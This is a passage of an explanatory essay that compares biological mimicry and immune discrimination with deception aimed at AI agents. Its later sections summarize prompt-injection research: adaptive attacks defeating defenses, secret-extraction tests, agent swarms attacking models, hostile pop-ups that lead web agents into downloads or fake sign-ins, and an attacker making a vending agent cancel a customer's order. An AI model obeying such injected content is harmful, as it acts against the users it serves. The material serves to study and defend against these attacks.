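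If the software can measure the odds in both arrangements, it can cancel the effect. The odds are 3 × 8.7 in one and 3/8.7 in the other, so their product is 9, and the square root of 9 is the original 3. This takes more computation because the choice must be repeated. It also works only for a bias that the developer already knows about and can reverse by rearranging the page, which excludes the effect of a persuasive description.

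Separating contexts is a more promising defense against persuasive wording. The harness that Robinson and colleagues tested does something like this by having the model rate a suggested action without seeing the adviser's arguments. A shopping agent could have one step extract prices, measurements and return terms, and another choose a product without seeing the seller's descriptions or badges. The splitfins had an easier task because biting and courting are different responses, so a female can lose one and keep the other. A product description, though, informs and persuades in the same words. Software that removes everything persuasive may also remove a real advantage that only the seller has described. If it keeps the seller's factual claims, it will keep any false ones too.

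An agent can instead require further evidence before it acts on an attractive cue, as spawning lampreys do. For a badge, it might check whether the marketplace awarded it and on what basis. Without this check, an agent may give weight to a claim it cannot verify, as several models did with invented textbook citations. But the lampreys' second cue, PZS, works partly because larvae gain nothing by smelling like males and so have no reason to hide it. They release it whether or not a spawning female is nearby. A dishonest seller does have a reason to hide evidence that would expose it, so the agent should get that evidence elsewhere, for example from the marketplace's record of returned purchases.

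## T cells and look-alike molecules: a biological defense built into a neural network

Single cells also have to tell genuine signals from look-alikes. Most cells in the body display fragments of the proteins inside them, and T cells, a type of white blood cell, inspect these fragments with receptors on their surface. Nearly all the fragments come from the body's own proteins, but an infected cell also displays a few from the invader. According to *Modeling T Cell Antigen Discrimination Based on Feedback Control of Digital ERK* (Altan-Bonnet and Germain, 2005), a few foreign fragments can trigger a T cell within seconds, while 100,000 to a million of the body's own do not, even though some of these differ from the foreign fragment by only one amino acid, one link in the protein chain. A T cell lets an infection spread if it misses the foreign fragments, and attacks healthy tissue if it reacts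 to the body's own.

The most useful difference between foreign fragments and the body's own is how long they stay attached to a T cell's receptors. Typical foreign fragments stay attached only 10 to 100 times as long as some of the body's own, according to *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (Bourassa, Achar and colleagues, 2025). A T cell cannot time each attachment and senses only totals across its receptors. If the body's own fragments are 100,000 times as common and stay attached a tenth as long, they still occupy about 10,000 times as many receptors, so the number of occupied receptors barely changes when foreign fragments are present.

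### A chain of reactions that works as a timer

In the 1970s John Hopfield and Jacques Ninio proposed kinetic proofreading to explain how cells make so few errors when they copy DNA and build proteins. Timothy McKeithan applied it to T cells in 1995. When a fragment attaches to the receptor, enzymes add phosphate groups one by one to the receptor's inner part. The receptor sends an activating signal only after the last step. If the fragment detaches earlier, the receptor loses its phosphates and the process starts over with the next fragment.

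Let φ be the rate at which steps happen and τ the average time a fragment stays attached. The chance that it stays for all N steps is

[φτ/(φτ + 1)]ᴺ.

Suppose there are four steps and φ is 0.1 per second. A fragment that stays bound for 10 seconds on average has a 1/2 chance of completing each step and a 1/16 chance of completing all four. One that stays for 1 second on average has a 1/11 chance at each step and a 1/14,641 chance overall. The chain turns a tenfold difference in binding time into a 915-fold difference in response.

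That is still too little if the body's own fragments are 100,000 times as common, because they would complete about 109 chains for every one that a foreign fragment completed. Seven steps would be enough to reverse this, but a foreign fragment would then complete the chain only once in 128 attachments. *Modulation of antigen discrimination by duration of immune contacts in a kinetic* describes how adding many steps makes the cell more selective but less able to detect rare foreign fragments. Xiao and Galstyan (2024), in *With the leisure of time, kinetic proofreading can still perform reliable ligand*, dispute a claim that extra steps generally don't help once chance variation is included, pointing out that it assumes the cell gets no extra time to decide.

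Real T cells are less selective than biologists once believed. Early measurements of OT-I, a widely used mouse receptor, suggested that a fragment that bound three times more weakly had to be 100,000 times more concentrated to activate the cell. Huhn, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025), in *Murine T-cell receptor OT-I exhibits imperfect discrimination between foreign and self-antigens*, measured the binding again and found that it was about 100 times weaker, not three. For other receptors, Pettmann, Huhn and colleagues (2021), in *The discriminatory power of the T cell receptor*, found that a threefold drop in binding strength raises the required concentration only about ninefold. Kinetic proofreading fits their data, with an estimated 2.7 steps and a delay of 2.8 seconds. T cells can therefore respond to the body's own fragments when there are enough of them, which helps explain autoimmune disease.

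### A brake that look-alikes can trigger

To explain how a T cell could respond to the quality of fragments regardless of their number, biologists added a brake to the theory. In these "adaptive proofreading" models, receptors that get partway along the chain, to step m, inhibit an enzyme that all receptors need for the last step. The cell's response is then

T = (k₁L₁τ₁ᴺ + k₂L₂τ₂ᴺ + …) / (k₁L₁τ₁ᵐ + k₂L₂τ₂ᵐ + …),

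where Lᵢ is the number of fragments of type i, kᵢ is how readily they attach and τᵢ is how long they stay. The top line is the activating signal and the bottom line is the brake. If all the fragments are of one type, their number cancels out and the response is τᴺ⁻ᵐ, which depends only on binding time.

Bourassa and colleagues describe evidence for such a brake. Mouse T cells whose receptors had only four of the usual ten phosphate-carrying regions responded more strongly to fragments but were poor at telling them apart. These receptors did not recruit SHP-1, an enzyme that removes phosphates and probably acts as the brake.

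The brake creates a weakness called antagonism, in which fragments that bind too briefly to activate the cell suppress its response to genuine ones. They stay long enough to apply the brake but seldom long enough to finish the chain. Suppose N is 4, m is 2, all fragments attach equally readily, and the cell should respond to binding times above 4 seconds, so that T has to exceed 4², or 16. Fifty foreign fragments that stay for 10 seconds give a response of 100. If 10,000 fragments that stay for 3 seconds join them, the response becomes

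(50 × 10⁴ + 10,000 × 3⁴) / (50 × 10² + 10,000 × 3²) ≈ 13.8,

and the cell does nothing, although the foreign fragments are still there.

Yousefi, Ruggieri and colleagues demonstrated this in cells with two kinds of receptor (*Cross-TCR Antagonism Revealed by Optogenetically Tuning the Half-Life of the TCR Ligand*, 2021). They activated one kind with an antibody and used red light to control how long a plant protein stayed attached to the other. Long attachments added to the cell's response, short ones reduced it, and very short ones had no effect. The plant protein could not have been blocking the antibody, because the two bound different receptors.

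Some mutated HIV fragments antagonize T cells, and researchers have proposed that this helps the virus escape. Such a fragment would be a deceptive signal that keeps T cells from responding to a real sign of infection.

### The same weakness in a neural network

In a study published in Physical Review X, Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making*, showed that antagonism corresponds mathematically to adversarial examples, the subtly altered pictures that fool image-recognition networks. They used a standard attack called the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel x, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would push the network's score J toward the wrong answer, then changes it by a small amount ε in that direction:

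change = ε · sign(slope of J with respect to x).

Each change is faint, but the pictures in the study had 784 pixels, and the network adds up their effects.

The researchers then applied this attack to the simplest cell in their framework, with N = 1 and m = 0, whose response is the average binding time. Each receptor took the place of a pixel, and the attacker could slightly change how readily a fragment attached to it and for how long. The attack shortened every binding time and made fragments with above-average times attach less readily and the others more readily. It also added fragments that attached weakly and briefly to empty receptors.

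Suppose L genuine fragments, each with k = 1, stay for a time τ, and R receptors are empty. The attack changes the response from τ to

[L(τ − ε) + εR · ε] / (L + εR).

With 100 genuine fragments, 30,000 empty receptors, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the response falls from 1 to about 0.26. Each change is only 0.01, but 30,000 of them together remove about three quarters of the response. Many weakly attached fragments affect the cell in the same way that many faint pixel changes affect the network.

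Proofreading removes most of this weakness. The table uses the earlier example, with 50 foreign fragments that stay for 10 seconds and a threshold of 4 seconds. The cell responds when the value is above 1.

| Fragments added to the 50 foreign ones | Averaging cell (N = 1, m = 0) | Proofreading cell (N = 4, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 that stay for 0.1 seconds | 0.04 | 6.1 |
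| 10,000 that stay for 1 second | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 that stay for 3 seconds | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The weakest fragments impair the averaging cell the most but barely affect the proofreading cell. Fragments just below the threshold stop both cells from responding.

Rademaker and colleagues distinguish two classes of cellular decision-making, one with m below 2 and one with m above 2. They repeatedly altered the non-foreign fragments in whatever direction most reduced the response, and counted the steps until the cell stopped responding. When m was below 2, the cell stopped responding almost at once, with hardly any change to the fragments. When m was above 2, this took 1,000 to 10,000 times as many steps, and many of the altered fragments ended up close to the threshold. A fragment with a very short binding time t lowers the response in proportion to tᵐ, so when m is large, small increases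 in t barely change the response.

The researchers suggest that the sensitive class suits tasks such as smell, where a faint input may matter, and that the robust class suits immune cells. Even in the robust class, some antagonism is mathematically unavoidable if a cell treats all its receptors alike and distinguishes molecules by quality regardless of quantity.

### The defense and its results

To copy the cell's defense, Rademaker and colleagues passed every pixel through a filter before the network saw the picture. With brightness x running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the filter replaces x with

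xᴺ / (xᴺ + θᴺ),

where θ is a threshold and N plays the part of the number of proofreading steps. They used N = 5 and θ = 0.5. If an attacker brightens a black pixel to 0.2, the filter reduces it to 0.01. If the attacker darkens a white pixel to 0.8, it comes out at 0.91, compared with 0.97 for an untouched one.

The tiny network had one hidden layer of four artificial neurons and classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. The team gradually blended a 7 into a 3 and tracked the network's score. Without the filter, the score changed in almost a straight line, and an attack with ε = 0.2 shifted the whole line so far that the network classified even the unblended 7 as a 3. With the filter, the attack had little effect. The score stayed nearly flat until about halfway through the blend, where a person would also start to see a 3, and then switched. The study presents these results as score curves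 and gives no accuracy rate for the defended network.

A different attack eventually fooled the defended networks, even after the team added a second defense that averaged each pixel with its neighbors. The attack turned individual pixels fully black or white, starting with those that affected the score most. But the resulting digits often looked ambiguous to people too. For example, a 6 on its way to becoming a 9 looked like a 5. These examples came from cases that needed at least about 20 changed pixels. In some other cases a single pixel was enough because, according to the researchers, the digits were already close to the network's decision boundary.

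The choice of pictures also helped the defense. In this collection of digits, about 82% of pixels are nearly black and 8% nearly white, according to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), so a filter that removes gray loses little information. Schott, Rauber and colleagues found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) that a leading defense did not do much better on these digits than rounding each pixel to black or white. The cell's defense may therefore have succeeded more because of the pictures than because of any special property of proofreading. The same filter would probably do more harm to a photograph, where shades of gray carry much of the detail.

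Even with digits, a receiver that ignores faint marks can miss something important. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pictures altered so that a person reads a different digit, although every change is so faint that it disappears when the pixel values are rounded. The network therefore receives the same input as before and confidently gives the old answer.

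### Later work

No later study appears to have tested this defense on a large network or a language model. The 2025 review by Bourassa, François and colleagues returns to the correspondence between antagonism and adversarial examples, but it describes no new version of the defense and calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *RAILS*, instead imitated B cells, the immune cells that make antibodies and improve them through rounds of copying, variation and selection. Their program evolves a varied set of examples to help classify each new picture. Compared with the classifier it was built on, it improved robustness by 5.62%, 12.56% and 4.74% on three sets of pictures, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. This supports the broader idea of learning from immunity, but it does not test proofreading.

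Researchers have also applied antagonism to cancer treatment. *CAR T cells* are T cells that doctors equip with an artificial receptor to attack cancer, but they can also damage healthy tissue. *Engineering TCR-controlled fuzzy logic into CAR T cells enhances therapeutic specificity* (2025) describes CAR T cells that also carry a natural receptor. When that receptor binds weakly to fragments on healthy tissue, it restrains the artificial one. In mice, these cells fought tumors better than ordinary CAR T cells and did minimal harm to healthy tissue. The weak signals are useful evidence that the cell should hold back, so filtering them out would make the treatment more dangerous.

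### Weak cues in text

The pixel filter has no direct equivalent for an agent that reads text, because a word is either present or absent. The closest thing to a faint pixel is a weak cue, such as a confident tone, a professional layout or another site that repeats the same claim. An agent that gives every page equal weight resembles the averaging cell. If it reads one official recall notice for a heater and 49 pages that praise the heater, the notice may have little effect on its conclusion.

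Suppose an agent finds 20 independent cues on a page, each 1.2 times as likely to appear on a genuine page as on a fake. Together they favor the page being genuine by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. But if a deceiver can easily produce all 20, fakes will have them as often as genuine pages do, and the cues provide no evidence. An agent that ignored every cue with a likelihood ratio below 3 would avoid this error, but it would also discard good evidence when the cues really are independent, as when 20 unconnected customers each report a slight problem.

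A T cell can discount weak contacts because a foreign fragment gives a strong signal by itself, and the receptor measures that signal directly. An agent often has only the sender's claim about how strong a cue is. The invented textbook citations in the study by Basta and colleagues looked like strong evidence, so they would have passed a filter that removed only weak-looking cues. A better filter would have to judge a cue by how hard it is to fake.

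Ignoring weak cues could still help by forcing deceivers to make bolder claims, much as the pixel filter forced attackers to make a few large changes. A specific claim, such as that a named laboratory has certified a heater, is easier for an agent to check than a reassuring tone.

An agent could also copy the chain of steps by acting on a claim only after it has passed several tests. If the tests are independent, and a true claim passes each one 90% of the time and a false claim 50% of the time, four tests let through 66% of true claims and 6% of false ones. In the theory of kinetic proofreading, the steps are likewise independent, so a fragment is as likely to detach during the fourth step as during the first. Four answers from the same language model would not be independent, so the tests would have to draw on different evidence, such as the laboratory's own register and the manufacturer's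 record of recalls.

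## Cuckoo finches and prinias: how the two sides of an arms race escalate

When receivers get better at rejecting fakes, the deceivers that still succeed are mainly those with the best fakes, and their offspring inherit the improvement. Biologists call this mutual adaptation coevolution, or an arms race. They have traced it in unusual detail in southern Zambia, where the cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of several small songbirds. Its hatchlings usually outcompete all of the host's own young, so a host that accepts a single cuckoo finch egg can lose its whole brood.

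### Variable eggs or finer discrimination

Hosts can become better at rejecting parasitic eggs by responding to smaller differences between eggs, or by evolving eggs that vary more from female to female, so that a parasite's egg seldom matches the others in the nest. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared three species that use these defenses to different degrees. They combined ten measurements of color, brightness and pattern into a single distance between any two eggs.

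| Species | Average distance between two females' eggs | Distance below which a quarter of rejected eggs fell | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | – |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias had the most variable eggs but usually rejected only eggs that looked quite different from their own. Red-faced cisticolas had the least variable eggs and rejected much closer matches. The study doesn't show whether prinias fail to see small differences or see them but accept the eggs anyway to avoid throwing out their own.

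To predict the rejection rates, the researchers put eggs from other nests of the same species into 125 prinia nests and 59 red-faced cisticola nests. They worked out which differences led the birds to reject an egg, then applied the results to random pairings of host eggs and real cuckoo finch eggs. The two defenses appeared about equally effective. These predictions are rough because the cisticola figure depends on only seven cuckoo finch eggs, and the measured differences explained only about a quarter of the variation in either species' decisions. Dixit and colleagues later predicted that prinias would reject 65% of cuckoo finch eggs.

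A prinia that already rejects most cuckoo finch eggs through fine discrimination gains less from laying variable eggs, and vice versa. Both defenses also have drawbacks. A bird that discriminates more finely is more likely to reject an unusual egg of its own, and variable eggs may be harder to hide from predators or less well protected from the sun.

### Forty years of eggs

John Colebrook-Robjent collected eggs in the same part of Zambia from 1969 to 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compared his prinia and cuckoo finch eggs with eggs from 2007 to 2009. The range of colors, as birds see them, had grown nearly fourfold in both species, after allowing for the larger modern samples. Olive prinia eggs had become much more common, and the most common color of cuckoo finch eggs had changed from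 red to blue.

If cuckoo finch eggs evolve to follow changes in their hosts' eggs, they should best match prinia eggs from the same period. Older prinia eggs matched older cuckoo finch eggs much better than they matched modern ones. Modern prinia eggs matched modern cuckoo finch eggs only slightly better than they matched older ones, and with equal sample sizes this difference was usually too small to rule out chance. The two species' colors also matched more closely in the past, which suggests that prinias have been changing faster than cuckoo finches. Cuckoo finches became better mimics of some pattern features and worse mimics of others.

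Comparing egg collections can't prove that each species caused the other's changes. Eggs can fade in storage, though the researchers argue that fading would not explain a change from mostly red to mostly blue. Birds arriving from elsewhere could also have brought new colors. Nobody has a similar collection from a place without cuckoo finches for comparison.

### Several fakes in one nest

A prinia knows what its own eggs look like. In *Repeated targeting of the same hosts by a brood parasite*, Stevens, Troscianko and Spottiswoode (2013) replaced eggs in 48 prinia nests so that foreign eggs equaled or outnumbered the bird's own. A bird that removed the odd egg out would often have thrown out its own. Instead, 25 prinias removed every foreign egg and left their own, 17 accepted every egg, and only three rejected an egg of their own.

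The team combined these results with earlier experiments that used a single foreign egg. As foreign eggs made up more of the clutch, prinias needed a larger difference in color before they rejected any. The researchers predicted that prinias would reject 64% of cuckoo finch eggs that closely matched their own in color if the nest held three host eggs and one parasitic egg, but only 9% if it held one host egg and two parasitic ones. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 29% to 89% and 1% to 45%.

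For cuckoo finch eggs in general, most of which match less well, the predicted rejection rate stayed near 80% whatever the mix. This is far above the 49% from the 2011 study, so the simulations are probably more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how many eggs prinias reject.

A cuckoo finch often lays more than one egg in the same nest. Of 62 nests with cuckoo finch eggs, two-thirds held two or three that appeared to come from the same female, and 36 of the 62 had no host eggs left. More than one cuckoo finch chick can survive in a nest because the chicks don't kill each other. In 11 of 13 nests that researchers followed almost until the chicks left, the hosts were raising two cuckoo finch chicks.

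A deceiver can do something similar to an AI agent by publishing several pages that support one another. An agent that believes whatever claim appears on most pages is like a bird that removes the odd egg out, and it will reject the truth once the fakes are in the majority. New and obscure subjects are the easiest to manipulate because there are fewer honest pages to outnumber. A deceiver would need 201 fake pages to outnumber 200 honest ones about a popular heater, but only four to outnumber three about a new one, and a language model can write four pages in minutes.

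Prinias do better than a majority vote because a cuckoo finch can't alter a prinia's memory of its own eggs. An agent looking up a fact seldom has a comparable record. It can count the owners of websites instead of the pages, much as Xiong and colleagues propose for reviewers who share a source of funds, but a deceiver can hide who owns a site. If the agent has a record that the deceiver could not have changed, it should not trust that record less just because many new pages contradict it. Prinias seem to make a similar mistake when foreign eggs outnumber their own.

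### How an arms race can turn out

Hosts could keep getting better at detecting fakes while parasites keep getting better at making them. This escalation can't go on forever with egg colors, because a bird has only a few pigments and some colors may attract predators. At the pace seen in Zambia, the eggs would soon reach those limits. Spottiswoode and Stevens therefore think prinias and cuckoo finches are more likely to go through cycles.

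Suppose prinias laid only red or blue eggs, accepted any egg of their own color and rejected the rest. If 80% of cuckoo finch eggs were red, a prinia that laid red eggs would accept 80% of the parasitic eggs it received, and one that laid blue eggs only 20%, so blue eggs would become more common among prinias. Cuckoo finches that laid blue eggs would then do better, and once they were common, red would again be the safer color for prinias. Egg colors over forty years are consistent with part of such a cycle but don't show a return to where they began.

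An arms race can also settle into a stable mix of acceptance and rejection. Davies calculated that reed warblers can do better by accepting well-matched eggs where cuckoos are rare. If cuckoos then became common, birds that rejected eggs would do better and cuckoos would have less success. The population could therefore stay near the point where accepters and rejecters do equally well.

Widespread acceptance does not prove that a population has reached this balance. Dunnocks, small brown birds, lay plain blue eggs yet accept spotted cuckoo eggs, perhaps because they have not had time to evolve a defense. American cowbirds offer some support for this explanation, since their long-standing hosts reject more eggs than their recent hosts do.

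The rattling cisticola may have won its arms race with the cuckoo finch at the Zambian site. Researchers have found no cuckoo finch eggs in 211 breeding records for the species there, although an occasional egg could have disappeared before they saw it. Cuckoo finches use rattling cisticolas as hosts elsewhere in Africa. In the 2011 experiments, the cisticolas still rejected 23 of 37 foreign eggs, even though these came from other rattling cisticolas and probably resembled their own more closely than a cuckoo finch's would. Such a victory may be temporary, since defenses can weaken when the threat disappears, as they did in reed warblers. Village weavers introduced to places without cuckoos now lay less variable eggs.

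A deceiver can succeed at one stage and face resistance at another. Davies wrote in 1999 that even hosts that reject common cuckoo eggs never reject the chick, which they feed until it is six times their weight. A parasite that is losing to one host can also switch to another that has no defenses yet.

### The life-dinner principle

In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides of an arms race often have unequal stakes. When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit risks its life and the fox risks only its dinner, so natural selection for speed is stronger on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

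The imbalance between cuckoos and their hosts usually favors the cuckoo. Every cuckoo alive today descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, while many hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo. The share of breeding attempts each side could lose gives a rough measure of the imbalance. Cuckoo finches try to lay in about 19% of prinia nests, so prinias that accepted every egg would lose at most 19% of their broods. Cuckoo finches whose eggs were always rejected would lose all their young, a share about five times as large. For common cuckoos and British reed warblers, the share is about 17 times as large, based on the 6% rate that Davies reports.

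The principle favors the receiver when a mistake is fatal and the deceiver has other ways to live. A male firefly that lands beside a hunting *Photuris* female may die, while she can wait for another male. But the speed of evolution also depends on whether a population has useful genetic variation, and a population with shorter generations can evolve faster. Prinias seem to have changed faster than cuckoo finches, even though prinias have less to lose.

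### When attackers revise their text

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to fit how a particular defense behaves. Many developers had tested their defenses only against fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against adaptive attacks. The attacks broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

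Two of these defenses change the text the model reads. Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text, let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power, so their results show that an attacker can break these defenses, but not that an ordinary attacker would find it easy.

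*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how long weak defenses can appear to work. The researchers gave a model three secrets and had another AI system try to extract them, sending ten attacks per round and learning from the replies.

| Defense | Attacks before a serious leak |
|---|---|
| Screening what the user writes | About 390 |
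| Rules against revealing secrets | About 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | About 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| Ordinary code that checks the model's replies | None in 15,000 |

None of these defenses had a serious leak in the first 250 attacks, so a short test would have made most of them look much safer than they were. The first five could rank differently if the test were repeated, because each figure seems to come from a single run. Combining the defenses without the code filter also worked fairly well. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies revealed fragments of the prompt, but none contained a secret.

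The filter's perfect score partly reflects how the team counted leaks. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the prompt, and the scoring looked for secrets and phrases from that same prompt, so both could have missed a secret revealed in an altered form. Some of the researchers also work for a company that sells security testing. Still, the filter succeeded mainly because it applied a fixed rule, and no argument can create an exception to a fixed rule. The filter could use such a rule because the exact text to block was known. An agent that sends emails or money needs rules about actions instead, such as those in CaMeL.

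Newer models resist adaptive attacks much better, but stronger attackers still succeed. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had groups of AI agents attack seven models in 100 scenarios (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The table shows the share of scenarios in which each of five of these models resisted every attempt.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
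|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was both the best defender and the best attacker. Its resistance rate fell from 87% after 150 attempts to 66% after 320. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have fallen only to about 74%. The larger drop suggests that the attackers learned as they went, though with 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance.

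These figures don't measure the risk to people who use the models. The attackers tried to make each model take a harmless but irrelevant action, and a model might resist a dangerous one more often. The researchers also switched off the defenses that Google runs outside its Gemini models. But the results show why fixed tests can mislead. Fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from a public contest work on recent Gemini models, yet at least one of those models failed in a third of these scenarios.

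Agents that operate websites have done worse in tests with hostile pop-ups. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of agent with about ten defenses each. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful step, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

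Most of these defenses gave little protection even against fixed pop-ups, which succeeded about 90% of the time with no defense. The best defense cut that rate to 16% for one kind of agent and 24% for the other, but adaptive pop-ups still succeeded about 80% of the time against both. Both agents ran on a small model with eight billion parameters, so leading models might do better.

### What training against automated attackers has gained

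Developers can also train a model to resist attacks by including examples of them in its training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues found that 2% of fixed attacks succeeded against one model trained this way, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. They argue that training helps only if the attacks keep changing to exploit the model's remaining weaknesses.

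OpenAI has tried this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an AI attacker trained against a varied group of models while those models learned to resist it. In smaller experiments, defenders trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those trained against an unchanging one. The team used many defenders because attackers that faced only one often settled on a narrow range of attacks.

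The company then used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. The team kept some kinds of attacks and tasks out of the training, including all agentic coding, to see whether the resistance would carry over. GPT-5.6 resisted these held-out attacks more than half the time, which is a real gain because the team had chosen attacks that had already succeeded against other models. An attacker who can try repeatedly would still succeed many times.

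Smaller models can gain from such training too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, which trains a model against an attacker rewarded for variety as well as success. It also teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against two small models trained this way, averaging 2.9% and 3.8%, and the models kept most of their usefulness. The stronger groups of attackers that Kurakin and colleagues used might succeed more often.

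Training can also make a receiver reject too many harmless signals. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on their hostile pop-ups, it stopped all the standard ones. But its false-alarm rate on similar, harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and to 77% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, much as prinias attack harmless female bishops that look like cuckoo finches.

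### How the two races differ

A cuckoo finch lays the same type of egg all her life, so if prinias reject it, any improvement has to come from later generations. Someone attacking an AI agent can revise a message hundreds of times in a day. Developers take longer to train and release a model, but they can give the same improvement to every copy at once, whereas a better defense in one prinia spreads only through its descendants.

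Unlike a cuckoo finch, an attacker of AI agents can practice on a copy of its target. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then made the real agent cut a price, order a product and cancel another customer's order. A company can limit how many attempts a stranger makes on its own service, and the drop from 87% to 66% in the tests of Gemini 4 Argon suggests that such limits help. But they don't stop anyone from practicing on a downloaded model or a similar agent elsewhere. Developers can also practice before they release a model.

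Rehearsal is especially useful to an attacker when the targets are identical. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a message that works. If a million agents share the weakness, those 1,000 attempts are enough to fool all of them. The attacker would need 1,000 attempts for each victim if every agent had its own weaknesses. Prinias are closer to the second case, because an egg that fools one female may look obviously wrong to her neighbor.

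Using different models might therefore limit the damage from one successful attack, but the evidence is mixed. Attacks that an early version of GPT-Red developed against one of nine models often failed against the other eight. The hostile pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues developed against one model succeeded 84% to 95% of the time against two others. Most of those pop-ups had worked against the original model before anyone revised them, so this result doesn't show that the three models share an unusual weakness.

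The races also differ in who bears the loss. A prinia that accepts a cuckoo finch's egg loses its own young, so its poor defense is less likely to reach the next generation. When an attacker fools an AI agent, the user usually loses the money or data, and the model doesn't change unless its developer learns of the loss and decides to act. Successful attacks are rare among the tasks agents perform, so a developer may gain more by making agents faster or more capable. The attacker's income, however, may depend entirely on fooling them. The same imbalance favors cuckoos. Developers can partly correct it because, unlike prinias, they can prepare for attacks that haven't happened yet. They would have more reason to do so if they had to compensate users who lost money.
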